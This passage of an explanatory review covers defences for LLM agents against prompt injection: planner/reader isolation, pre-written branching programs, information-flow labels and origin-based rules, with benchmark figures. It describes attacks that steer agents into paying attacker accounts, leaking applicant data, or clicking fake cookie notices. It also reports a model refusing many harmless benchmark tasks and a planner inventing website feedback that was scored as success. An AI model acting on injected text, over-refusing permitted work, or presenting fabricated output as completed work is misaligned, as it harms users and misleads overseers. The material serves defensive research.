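Hu and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for this system. They optimised short messages against the planner and wrote bug reports that made the reader copy those messages into its hints, which it did every time. The detector stopped most of the messages, but at least one got through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the planner carried out the attack in 11 of them, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. At a 4.7% success rate, 55 runs would produce two or three successes on average and none about 7% of the time, so the result fits their explanation that success depends partly on chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports could therefore succeed eventually, even if each attempt is unlikely to work.

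In a smaller test, the agent became more useful and attacks succeeded more often as the limit on hints increased from 50 to 200 characters. At 50 and 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. Hints seem to recover nearly all the usefulness that the typed handoff loses on bug fixing, though the two studies used different agents and different selections of tasks. But the developer gives up the guarantee and relies on the planner and the detector to resist any attack that fits into 100 characters.

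## Writing the plan as a program with branches

A free-text hint lets the planner react to what a reader has found, but the hint can carry an attack. The code-then-execute pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present as an extreme form of the dual LLM pattern, keeps untrusted text away from the planner. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request alone, and the program calls tools and isolated readers as it runs. The program can include loops and conditions, so the planner can specify in advance how to respond to different tool results.

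### A hotel booking, line by line

One of the case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a booking assistant that finds free time slots and makes reservations with outside providers. Suppose a user wants the cheapest hotel in Lisbon for two nights, with breakfast, a rating above 4 and a price of at most €150 a night. If no hotel qualifies, the user wants a reminder on Friday to look again. The planner might write this program (the tools are invented):

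```
1   hotels = search_hotels("Lisbon", "12 March", "14 March")
2   best = None
3   for h in hotels:
4       text = get_description(h.id)
5       breakfast = reader("Is breakfast included?", text, bool)
6       if breakfast and h.rating > 4 and h.price <= 150:
7           if best is None or h.price < best.price:
8               best = h
9   if best is not None:
10      book(best.id, "12 March", "14 March", room="standard", comments="")
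11  else:
12      create_reminder("Friday", "Look for a Lisbon hotel again")
```

All twelve lines exist before the search runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes them.

| Lines | What untrusted data can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing, until the search returns | The city and the dates |
| 3 | How often the loop runs | The steps inside the loop |
| 4–5 | The description of a hotel and the answer about its breakfast | The question, and the answers about other hotels |
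| 6–8 | Which hotel the program picks | The criteria |
| 9 | Whether the program books a hotel or sets a reminder | That it does exactly one of the two |
| 10 | Which hotel receives the booking | The dates, the room type, the comments and the number of bookings |
| 12 | Nothing | The day and the text of the reminder |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list three instructions that a hostile hotel might hide in its description. The first two, to book an expensive suite and to put the user's data in the comments field, fail because line 10 already contains the room type and an empty comment. The third, to always book this hotel, can partly succeed through branch steering, which the pattern doesn't prevent. The reader may report a breakfast that doesn't exist. The hotel still needs a good rating and the lowest price, but it sets its own price, and false reviews can raise its rating.

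The program also has an ordinary bug. It compares the prices in the search results but doesn't pass a maximum price to the booking tool, so a hotel could advertise one price and charge another. A careful planner would also pass the €150 limit to the booking call on line 10.

The pattern offers no protection against the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a user who makes a reservation and also asks for earlier customers' recorded allergies. The planner would write a program for that request too, so the booking service has to control which records each account can read.

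### CaMeL's planner, interpreter and reader

CaMeL is a working system of this kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

- The planner receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, without arbitrary "while" loops or free use of "break".
- The interpreter executes the program, makes the tool calls and stores every result as a variable.
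- The program calls the isolated reader like a function and gets back an answer in a prescribed form.

The interpreter also labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, so that policies can block a call that uses the wrong data.

The planner has to know the format of every result in advance. In the hotel program, line 6 works only if each search result has a field called "price". An ordinary agent can find this out by looking at the first result. To test CaMeL, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* had to add the return format to every tool description in two benchmarks, as the original evaluation of CaMeL had also required. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a fixed set of tools, but less so for an agent whose users connect their own.

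### What branches recover

Let D be the set of everything the tools could return, and let P(d) be the sequence of calls that program P makes when they return d. An attacker who controls part of d can influence which sequence runs, but only within the set

{P(d) : d ∈ D},

which the planner fixed before it read any data. For a fixed list of calls, this set has a single member, apart from the values that fill the blanks. A program with n independent yes-or-no conditions can have up to 2ⁿ.

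A data-independent task has one sequence of calls that works whatever the tools return. A program has to meet a weaker condition:

∀d ∈ D: P(d) ∈ ⟦t⟧(d),

where ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of sequences that solve task t when the data is d. No single sequence works for the hotel request, because a booking is right for some search results and a reminder for others, but one program can handle both.

In principle, a program that meets this condition nearly always exists, but the planner has to write it without knowing d and will include only the cases it foresees. If it doesn't foresee that the hotel's website will email the user a one-time password before accepting the booking, the program will have no line that opens the mailbox and will fail just as a fixed list of calls would.

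The planner could avoid such failures with a loop in which the reader picks the next tool and the interpreter calls it. It could handle almost any surprise, but text on the hotel's page could then determine which tool is called. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the guarantee to programs that don't let the reader direct the control flow in this way. A designer can't assume that a program is safe just because the planner wrote it before seeing any data.

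### From typed tools to screens

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues tested how much a planner can foresee when the agent operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. A tool that sends an email has named arguments and always does the same thing, but a click at a pair of screen coordinates might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is there. The planner also can't list every possible screen state, because windows, layouts and pop-ups vary without limit. Computer-use agents normally handle this by looking at a new screenshot before every action.

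CaMeL-NOVA, the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues built, replaces this with a method they call observe, verify, act. Suppose the planner expects that a website may show a cookie banner:

1. **Observe.** The program has an isolated reader, in this case a model that can process images, describe the current screen.
2. **Verify.** Another call to an isolated model compares the description with the planner's prediction that a cookie banner is visible. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch.
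3. **Act.** If there is a banner, the reader returns the coordinates of its "accept" button, and the program clicks there. It then checks whether the screen has changed, and if not, it tries another description of the button.

The planner never receives the outcome of any of these steps. Foerster and colleagues found the method by studying successful programs. They put it into the planner's instructions, along with routines that most browser tasks need, such as checking whether a browser is already open, so the planner only has to work out what is specific to the task.

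The programs became much longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, whose tools have typed arguments.

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use, without the method | Computer use, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a reader's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

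On any given attempt, about half of the steps in a program are fallbacks that don't run. If forty branches were independent, they would allow 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, different runs. Many branches are nested, so the real number is smaller, but still far too large for a person to review every run.

Some tasks are hard to plan this way. In one, a browser shows a website about medicines, and the user wants to browse its natural products database. The route goes through a general link about drugs and then a list of categories, and no link on the first page mentions natural products. A person would look around, but the planner has to guess the route. It tended to leave the site and search the web for another natural products database, so Foerster and colleagues had to add strong instructions to stay on the open website.

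### What the OSWorld scores mean

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Scripts check the results of 339 tasks, and the benchmark counts the other 30 as solved by default. They claim that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend heavily on repeated attempts.

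The researchers first ran three agents without a defence, allowing one attempt of at most 15 steps per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks, OpenCUA-32B solved 76 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 60. The researchers then used the same models as readers in CaMeL-NOVA, mostly on the tasks each had already solved.

| Reader and tasks | Solved in one attempt | Within three | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|
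| Claude, its own 109 tasks | 31 (28.4%) | 57 (52.3%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA, its own 76 tasks | 22 (28.9%) | 37 (48.7%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS, its own 60 tasks | 25 (41.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| UI-TARS, its own 60 tasks, without observe, verify, act | 4 (6.7%) | 11 (18.3%) | – |
| UI-TARS, all 339 tasks | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) | – |

The protected Claude agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, or 57%, but it had five attempts at each task and the unprotected agent had one. When both get one attempt, the figure is 28%. The 28% is a little unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because the unprotected agent would probably also miss some of those 109 tasks on a second run. Even so, a user who switched to the protected agent and ran each task once would notice that it solved far fewer tasks.

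The 19% gain appears to compare 24.4% for UI-TARS alone with 29.0% for the protected version, a rise of 4.6 percentage points, with the 30 default successes included in both. That comparison gives the protected version three attempts and UI-TARS alone only one. With one attempt each, the protected agent solved 51 of the 339 tasks and the unprotected one solved 60. The protected version also uses a much stronger model, apparently GPT-5, to write its programs, so even a real gain wouldn't mean that isolation makes an agent more capable.

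The measure behind these numbers is pass@k, the share of tasks in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, it would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If every attempt at every task had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would solve 81% of the tasks. Claude solved 57% with five attempts and about 73% with twenty, so some tasks must be much harder for the planner than others, and repeating the same approach doesn't help much with those.

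Pass@k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. OSWorld checks this with a script, but a user would have to check it themselves. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is an upper bound, and suggest generating several programs in parallel and selecting the best, or merging them into one. This could work if the selection happens before anything runs. But trying five programs in turn can do damage when their actions have serious consequences. For example, three of them might each book a hotel before the fourth does what the user wanted.

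The number of attempts allowed can change which planner looks best. On 17 of the tasks that UI-TARS had solved, GPT-5 led nine planners by solving 12 within five attempts, followed by Grok-4 with 10. In a single attempt, GPT-5 solved 3, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 5. GPT-5 gained more from repeated attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote very similar programs each time and rarely recovered from a failure. With so few tasks, these differences are only suggestive.

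The choice of reader made little difference. On the same 60 tasks, the three readers reached between 65.0% and 68.3% in five attempts, though one has 7 billion parameters and another was a frontier model. A user can run a small reader locally, which keeps screenshots away from the company that provides the planner. Foerster and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the planner and should rise as models reason better. All nine planners date from 2025, so newer ones may already do better.

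They also conclude that computer tasks depend less on live data than they appear to. The results partly support this, since programs written without seeing the screen solved dozens of tasks that agents normally handle one screenshot at a time. But the single-attempt scores show that planners often fail to foresee what they need to.

### Agents that call other agents

In larger systems, one agent often delegates parts of a task to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) shows that such a system can be vulnerable even if every agent runs CaMeL.

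In the paper's main example, the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, has its reader write the summary, and sends the summary in a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treats this message as its user's request, so its planner reads it in full. This let an injection in the database reach the planner, which added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The paper calls this boundary laundering.

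Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, splits every message between agents into an instruction and values. The receiving planner can read the instruction, which is text such as "send the recipient the provided content". The receiving program can use the values without showing them to its planner. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result.

The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among two to four specialised agents. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The table shows benign utility over the 97 tasks.

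| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it misclassified the benchmark as an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

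The paper calls the loss of usefulness modest for the strongest models, which seems generous. GPT-5.5 completed 84 tasks without CaMeL and 64 with it, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded against it even without CaMeL. For its users, the benefit would have been a guarantee against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. That guarantee can still be worth the lost tasks because, as the researchers point out, large tests with adaptive attacks have broken every frontier model so far.

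On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell by 8 points (from 87.5% to 79.5%) and Fable 5's by 20.5 (from 88.4% to 67.9%). The loss tends to shrink as models improve, but it also depends on the tasks.

Most failures occurred because the planner wrote the program before seeing the data. Sometimes a result showed that another action was necessary, but the program had no line for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the calling program continued without detecting the substitution. A planner that had read the reply might have noticed it. Within this pattern, the program can catch such substitutions by checking that the reply covers what it requested.

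Some of the successes are doubtful too. One task was to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro's program under multi-CaMeL contained the finished feedback, including praise for one site's clean design, before either page had loaded. The planner had made it up, although the program could have had a reader write the feedback from the page. The paper presents this run as a completed task.

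### Checking a program before it runs

Because the program exists before any action takes place, software can check it first. CaMeLoT (September 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL:

1. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the steps between them.
2. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through the diagram, tests the program against a set of rules.
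3. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and repairs the program.
4. Once no path breaks a rule, CaMeL runs the program with its usual checks.

The rules are formulas in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. "AG" means that something holds at every point on every path, "AX" that it holds at every next point, "AF" that every path eventually reaches it, and "EF" that at least one path does. For the hotel program, a rule against booking twice would be

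AG(book ⇒ AX AG ¬book).

The program passes because its only booking call is outside the loop. It would fail AF(book), which requires every path to reach a booking, because one path ends in a reminder instead. It would pass EF(book), which requires at least one path to do so.

Rules of this kind can cover the whole run, whereas CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved it. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, after it had spent time and money on the investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs for such an agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result confirms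 that the method works but is little evidence of how often it would help.

The check ignores the program's conditions and treats every branch as possible, so it can reject a safe program. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and modelled CaMeLoT's rules on CaMeL's policies. They switched off repair, except when a program used an operation that CaMeLoT doesn't support.

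| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |
| Only CaMeLoT's check let it succeed | 9 |
| Both allowed a program that didn't do the job | 22 |
| Both blocked the program | 17 |

CaMeL alone completed 49 tasks (51%). In actual use, a program would have to pass both systems, which would leave only the 42 tasks in the first row (43%). Repair should recover some of the other seven. The planner caused the 22 failures in the fourth row, and a stronger model would probably avoid many of them. The 17 blocked programs are over-defence, since there was no attack to block.

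CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, for example that the program must be able to reach a booking step. Checking a program against these rules can reveal that it is safe but doesn't do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT identified exactly the required consequential actions for 85 of the 97 tasks.

### What it takes to build and run one

Foerster and colleagues say that making CaMeL-NOVA useful took about as much engineering as building an ordinary computer-use agent. The planner needs long instructions and writes long programs. The researchers measured token use on 17 OSWorld tasks, with five attempts per task for the protected systems.

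| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.8 million | 13,000 | Not counted (local model) |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 3.0 million | 456,000 | $5.40 |
| Fides-NOVA | 51.7 million | 1.9 million | $76.07 |

In Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, the planner writes one step at a time and can open selected values. Foerster and colleagues let the planner read true-or-false results, with a cap on how often it could query the same variable. Fides solved 40 of the 60 UI-TARS tasks within five attempts, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA's 39. But it cost 14 times as much because it reread its history at every step, so writing the whole program at once is much cheaper as well as stricter.

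CaMeL-NOVA cost $5.40 in total, or about 6 cents per attempt if all 85 attempts ran. The planner accounted for $3.90 of that, reading about 7,300 tokens and writing about 3,700 for each program. The user has to wait for the planner to finish writing before the first click. The run itself adds more delay, because a single click can require four model calls, compared with one per step for an ordinary agent: one to describe the screen, one to compare the description with the prediction, one to find the button, and one to check that the reader looked for the right thing.

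Programs can also crash if the planner uses a feature that the restricted language lacks or gets the format of a result wrong. Without "break", a program can't leave a loop early, so CaMeL-NOVA's programs fill the remaining rounds with a call that does nothing.

Letting the planner retry after a crash reopens a channel to it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* cites a finding by Garby, Gordon and Sands that CaMeL's retry loop can leak information, because whether a program fails may depend on private or untrusted data. Each failure gives the planner a little information, which accumulates over repeated retries. Multi-CaMeL never retries, which closes this channel but turns every crash into a failed task. A compromise would be to allow one or two retries and give the planner only an error code from a fixed list.

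The same critique identifies a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "false" and changes it to "true" only if a reader finds a merger mentioned in an email. If the reader finds none, the line that changes the variable never runs, and the interpreter may still treat the variable as trusted even though its value now depends on the email. Multi-CaMeL inherits this gap, so untrusted data could occasionally influence an instruction to another agent. Because the pattern's guarantee depends on the interpreter enforcing it correctly, developers have to test the interpreter as carefully as any other security software.

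## Limiting what untrusted data can do inside a fixed plan

A program written in advance fixes which actions an agent can take, but untrusted data can still supply the arguments of a permitted action, such as the payee of a payment, and determine which permitted branch runs. Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish control flow integrity from data flow security, and such a plan guarantees only the first.

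If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, for example, a doctored bill can supply the attacker's account number. The isolated reader extracts the number correctly, and the program makes the payment as planned.

### Labels that stay with a value

CaMeL and Fides address this with information-flow control, a technique from conventional computer security. It has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, software labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
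2. When a program or a model computes a new value, that value inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before each consequential call, a rule checks the labels of the arguments.

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a CaMeL rule as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

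In Fides, a label says whether a value is trusted and lists its permitted readers. For an email, Costa and colleagues suggest the sender and the recipients. If z is computed from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. When a model writes the summary, Fides counts everything in the model's context as an input, because it can't determine precisely which parts influenced the output. So if one of twenty emails in the context is untrusted, the whole summary is untrusted.

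Costa and colleagues use two basic rules:

- A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- A call may send data only to people who are among its permitted readers.

Under the second rule, an injection can still trigger a message, but the message can contain only what its recipient was already allowed to read. The first rule is often too strict, so a developer can relax it for individual arguments. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but letting the message depend on a web search.

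### One payment, allowed and blocked

A payment rule might require a trusted payee but accept an untrusted amount below a limit the user has set. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter example, in which both must be trusted. The table shows how the first rule applies to an €84 electricity bill for two versions of the request.

| Step | "Pay this bill to account 111, up to €200" | "Pay this bill" |
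|---|---|---|
| The program reads the file | The text is untrusted | The text is untrusted |
| A reader extracts the amount | €84, untrusted | €84, untrusted |
| The program gets the payee | From the request, trusted | From the reader, untrusted |
| The rule checks the payment | Allows it | Blocks it |

With the first request, a doctored bill could raise the amount to €200, but the money would still go to the account the user named. With the second, the rule blocks the payment even if the bill is genuine, because a genuine account number from the file has the same label as a false one.

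The payee can see the payment's reference line, so the rule about readers needs to cover it. If only the user may read the transaction history, the rule blocks any payment containing text derived from that history. This would stop AutoDojo's attack on the simulated bank.

### What the checks cost in Fides

Fides also labels the planner's context. When a tool returns a list of transactions, the planner can read the trusted fields, such as the dates, while Fides replaces the untrusted ones with references. If the planner opens an untrusted value, its whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every call it chooses afterwards. A label can also record a value's type, so a rule could allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block free text. If a rule blocks a call, the planner receives a message and can try something else.

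Costa and colleagues measured benign utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary loop, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

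Adding the rules to an ordinary agent halves its usefulness, because its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads anything from outside. Fides keeps more of its usefulness under the rules, but it starts from a lower level. Of the 34 points it loses in total, about 24 come from the planner working with references and 11 from the rules. Travel is an exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so hiding data from the planner gains little there.

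Under attack, the gap is smaller: the undefended agent completes 72.0% of the user's tasks on average and Fides with checks 50.2%.

With the checks on, no attack broke the rules. AgentDojo scored three attacks on Fides as successful, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reviewing the runs by hand. Their review excluded calls that the system had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and injections that changed only the wording of a text.

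They also had an advantage in labelling the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so they have to either mark more fields, which blocks more legitimate calls, or risk missing a field that an attack uses.

Many of the blocked calls were legitimate. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the action the user asked for. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended behaviour, which is consistent with their rules, but the user's task still isn't completed.

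### ROPE checks the source instead of the derivation

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid some of this loss by ignoring how the agent arrived at a value. Most of them also worked on AutoDojo. ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement) leaves the agent in the ordinary loop, free to read anything and change its plan, and checks only the sensitive arguments of calls that change something:

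1. Once for each set of tools, the developer lists the state-changing tools, their sensitive parameters and a default rule for each parameter. For a payment, the sensitive parameter is the recipient.
2. For each request, a model called the router reads the request, this list and trusted facts about the user's account, but no tool results. It identifies the sources that the user named and adjusts the rules where the defaults don't fit.
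3. During the run, code records the origin of every text the agent reads.
4. Before a state-changing call, code checks that each sensitive value meets its rule.

ROPE accepts three origins: the user's request and identity, authenticated sources that the user named, and the user's own records, such as the order numbers in a shop's order history. A rule m that depends on origin admits, at step t, the values

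Adm_t(m) = {v : v occurs whole in some text c ∈ C_t(a), with a ∈ A(m)},

where A(m) is the set of origins the rule accepts and C_t(a) is the set of texts from origin a so far. "Whole" means that a trusted text containing "notevil.com" does not admit "evil.com". The rule stays the same throughout the task, but the set of admitted values grows as the agent reads more trusted texts.

ROPE's default rule for payments accepts a recipient from the user's request or from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to pay the rent to the account in their landlord's latest email, and the platform has verified the sender's address, ROPE allows the payment. It doesn't accept an account from a stranger who emails claiming to be the landlord.

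A file usually has no verified author, so ROPE treats everything in it as untrusted, even if the user named the file. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the supplier's website and pay it following the instructions in the bill. The agent finds the bill and tries to pay 1,810 to the account listed in it. ROPE blocks the payment because the account number appears only in the bill, even though there is no attack.

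Under a rule based on origin, unlike with labels, a hostile email doesn't affect whether the agent's later calls are allowed, provided their sensitive values also appear in an accepted source. But an injection can still make the agent choose the wrong account among the accepted ones. The rule also refuses any value the agent calculated itself, even correctly, unless the result also appears in a trusted text. This is a problem for sums of money, and ROPE's list doesn't mark payment amounts as sensitive.

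ROPE lowered benign utility on AgentDyn for all four models that Ma and colleagues tested:

| Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, ROPE | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

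Ma and colleagues say ROPE retains up to 84% of the undefended agent's task completion. That figure is for GPT-4o, and the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 59%.

Without an attack, 215 of 411 runs across AgentDyn and three of AgentDojo's environments failed, and 96 of those included a call that ROPE had refused. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in untrusted data, as with the electricity bill. In ten, the agent had worded something differently from the request, such as the title of a calendar event, so the texts didn't match. In the other three, a rule was stricter than the task required.

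### Someone has to write the rules

The rules in these systems need to fit both the tools and the request. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft ROPE's list of sensitive parameters and reviewed it themselves. They consider this a limited job because a developer does it once for each set of tools. The router then adapts the rules to each request. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, benign utility was 18.3% when every sensitive value had to come from the request, 25.0% with the default rules alone, and 36.7% with Opus as the router.

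A weaker router can undo much of the protection. Over AgentDyn's 60 tasks, Opus loosened two rules and Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. With Gemini as the router, attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. A developer can forbid the router to loosen any default rule. This restriction brought attack success to zero with every router tested, but benign utility with the three cheaper routers was then only 15.0% to 18.3%.

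Rules can also cover combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that can, for example, prevent an agent from sending external email after it has read a confidential document, even if it has permission to do each separately. Muruaga proves that no prohibited combination can occur, but only if the list of prohibitions is complete. The system doesn't check argument values, so it wouldn't detect a false account number in a permitted payment. It lowered utility on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

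Instead of blocking a call, the agent can ask the user to confirm it. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue", in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can manipulate the person who approves. In the electricity bill example, even a careful user needs a second source for the account number, because someone who only checks it against the bill will approve the attacker's account.

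### Steering the agent into the wrong branch

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering, in which false data selects the branch, on agents that operate a web browser. The agents' plans nearly always include a routine for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The reader classified it as real, and the program clicked on it as planned, which opened the attacker's website.

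Labels can stop untrusted data from steering some branches. In Fides, once the planner has opened an untrusted value, the first rule blocks every later consequential call. But this also blocks legitimate conditional actions, such as booking a hotel only if its rating is above 4.

This protection also depends on labelling the right fields as untrusted. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides treated the amounts as trusted and the subject lines as untrusted. The planner flagged a transaction as suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password without breaking a rule. A stranger could presumably trigger the same password change by sending the user an unusually large payment.

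Rules about arguments are hard to apply to a mouse click, because its only arguments are screen coordinates. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks. They compared what the reader reported with the web page's underlying structure, and used a second model to judge whether the reader's answer matched the screen and the instruction. The first check caught the fake notice in some kinds of advertisement but missed it in others. Advertisements with small pixel changes got past both checks. Broader versions of the checks flagged many legitimate pages.

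### Restricting each branch in advance

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, check what a click causes instead of the click itself. On a website, a consequential click normally sends a web request, and the address and fields of that request show what it does. Their system, COBRA, also checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. It restricts each branch before the agent reads any untrusted data:

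1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If a security-critical value is missing and the plan has no authorised source for it, COBRA asks the user at this point.
2. Ordinary code finds the branches in the program. The planner then specifies which destinations and tools each branch may use, and which values it may send.
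3. During the run, an isolated reader reports what is on the screen in a prescribed format. Code selects the branch and activates its restrictions, in addition to those of any branch that contains it. When the program leaves the branch, its permissions expire.
4. All web requests and MCP calls pass through software that rejects any that break the active restrictions.

For the hotel request, the planner could let the booking branch send one request for the user's dates, at no more than €150 a night. The other branch could use only the reminder tool. A hotel with false ratings could still get the booking, but it couldn't charge €300 or send the user's data to another site.

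To test this, the researchers built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's drug dosage. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent in the ordinary loop and 89.5% against a plain dual LLM agent. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the component that each group of attacks targeted, attacks succeeded 87.6% of the time on average, so weak attacks alone don't explain COBRA's result.

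COBRA retained 97% of the plain dual LLM agent's benign utility. It blocked a legitimate action in 4 of 138 cases without an attack, all in tests where permissions changed between branches or accumulated across nested ones.

### What the zero covers

The same researchers designed the benchmark and the defence, and several of them had built the dual LLM agent used for comparison. They count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the restrictions active at that point. An attack that steers the program into a permitted branch and stays within its restrictions therefore doesn't count, even if the agent books the wrong hotel. The absence of successful attacks shows that COBRA enforced its restrictions in these tests, but not that false data can't influence which branch the agent takes.

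Only 74 of the 199 attack cases were suitable for the two comparison agents, which can't use MCP. The attacker also couldn't adapt to the plan COBRA had written, although an attacker who knows the user's task may be able to guess much of the plan.

An agent loses some performance by planning without seeing the screen, and the 97% doesn't include that loss. On 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark that combines desktop programs with MCP tools, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% in the ordinary loop and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts per task. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 42.1% and 25.5%. COBRA did better than the ordinary loop when GPT-5 planned for the small model UI-TARS (36.8% against 23.5% for UI-TARS alone), but that comparison gives COBRA a much stronger planner.

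Having the planner write five programs and merge them into one recovered some of the loss. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, it raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. The merged program cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning including retries.

Without a sitemap, here a list of the operations a site offers and the fields each one uses, COBRA can only restrict which websites the agent contacts. The researchers tested it against 19 attacks from WASP, another benchmark, that tried to send unauthorised requests. COBRA blocked all 19 with sitemaps but only five without them, because the other 14 used the same site as the user's task. For example, an agent that was supposed to post a comment on a code-hosting site could add an access key there instead.

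Websites rarely publish such lists. The researchers' tool for generating them found every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another. The user also has to review and approve each list, and do so again whenever it changes.

### Wrong rules, and harm that no rule catches

Proofs about these systems show that the software enforces its rules, so the proofs are only as useful as the rules and labels. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter that has a rule about where its value comes from. Their proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, that the user's own records contain only trusted values, and that the developer has listed every harmful parameter. Rewording an injection can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, but a parameter missing from the developer's list gets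 no protection. In COBRA, a model writes the restrictions, and if it omits a price limit, the system allows any price.

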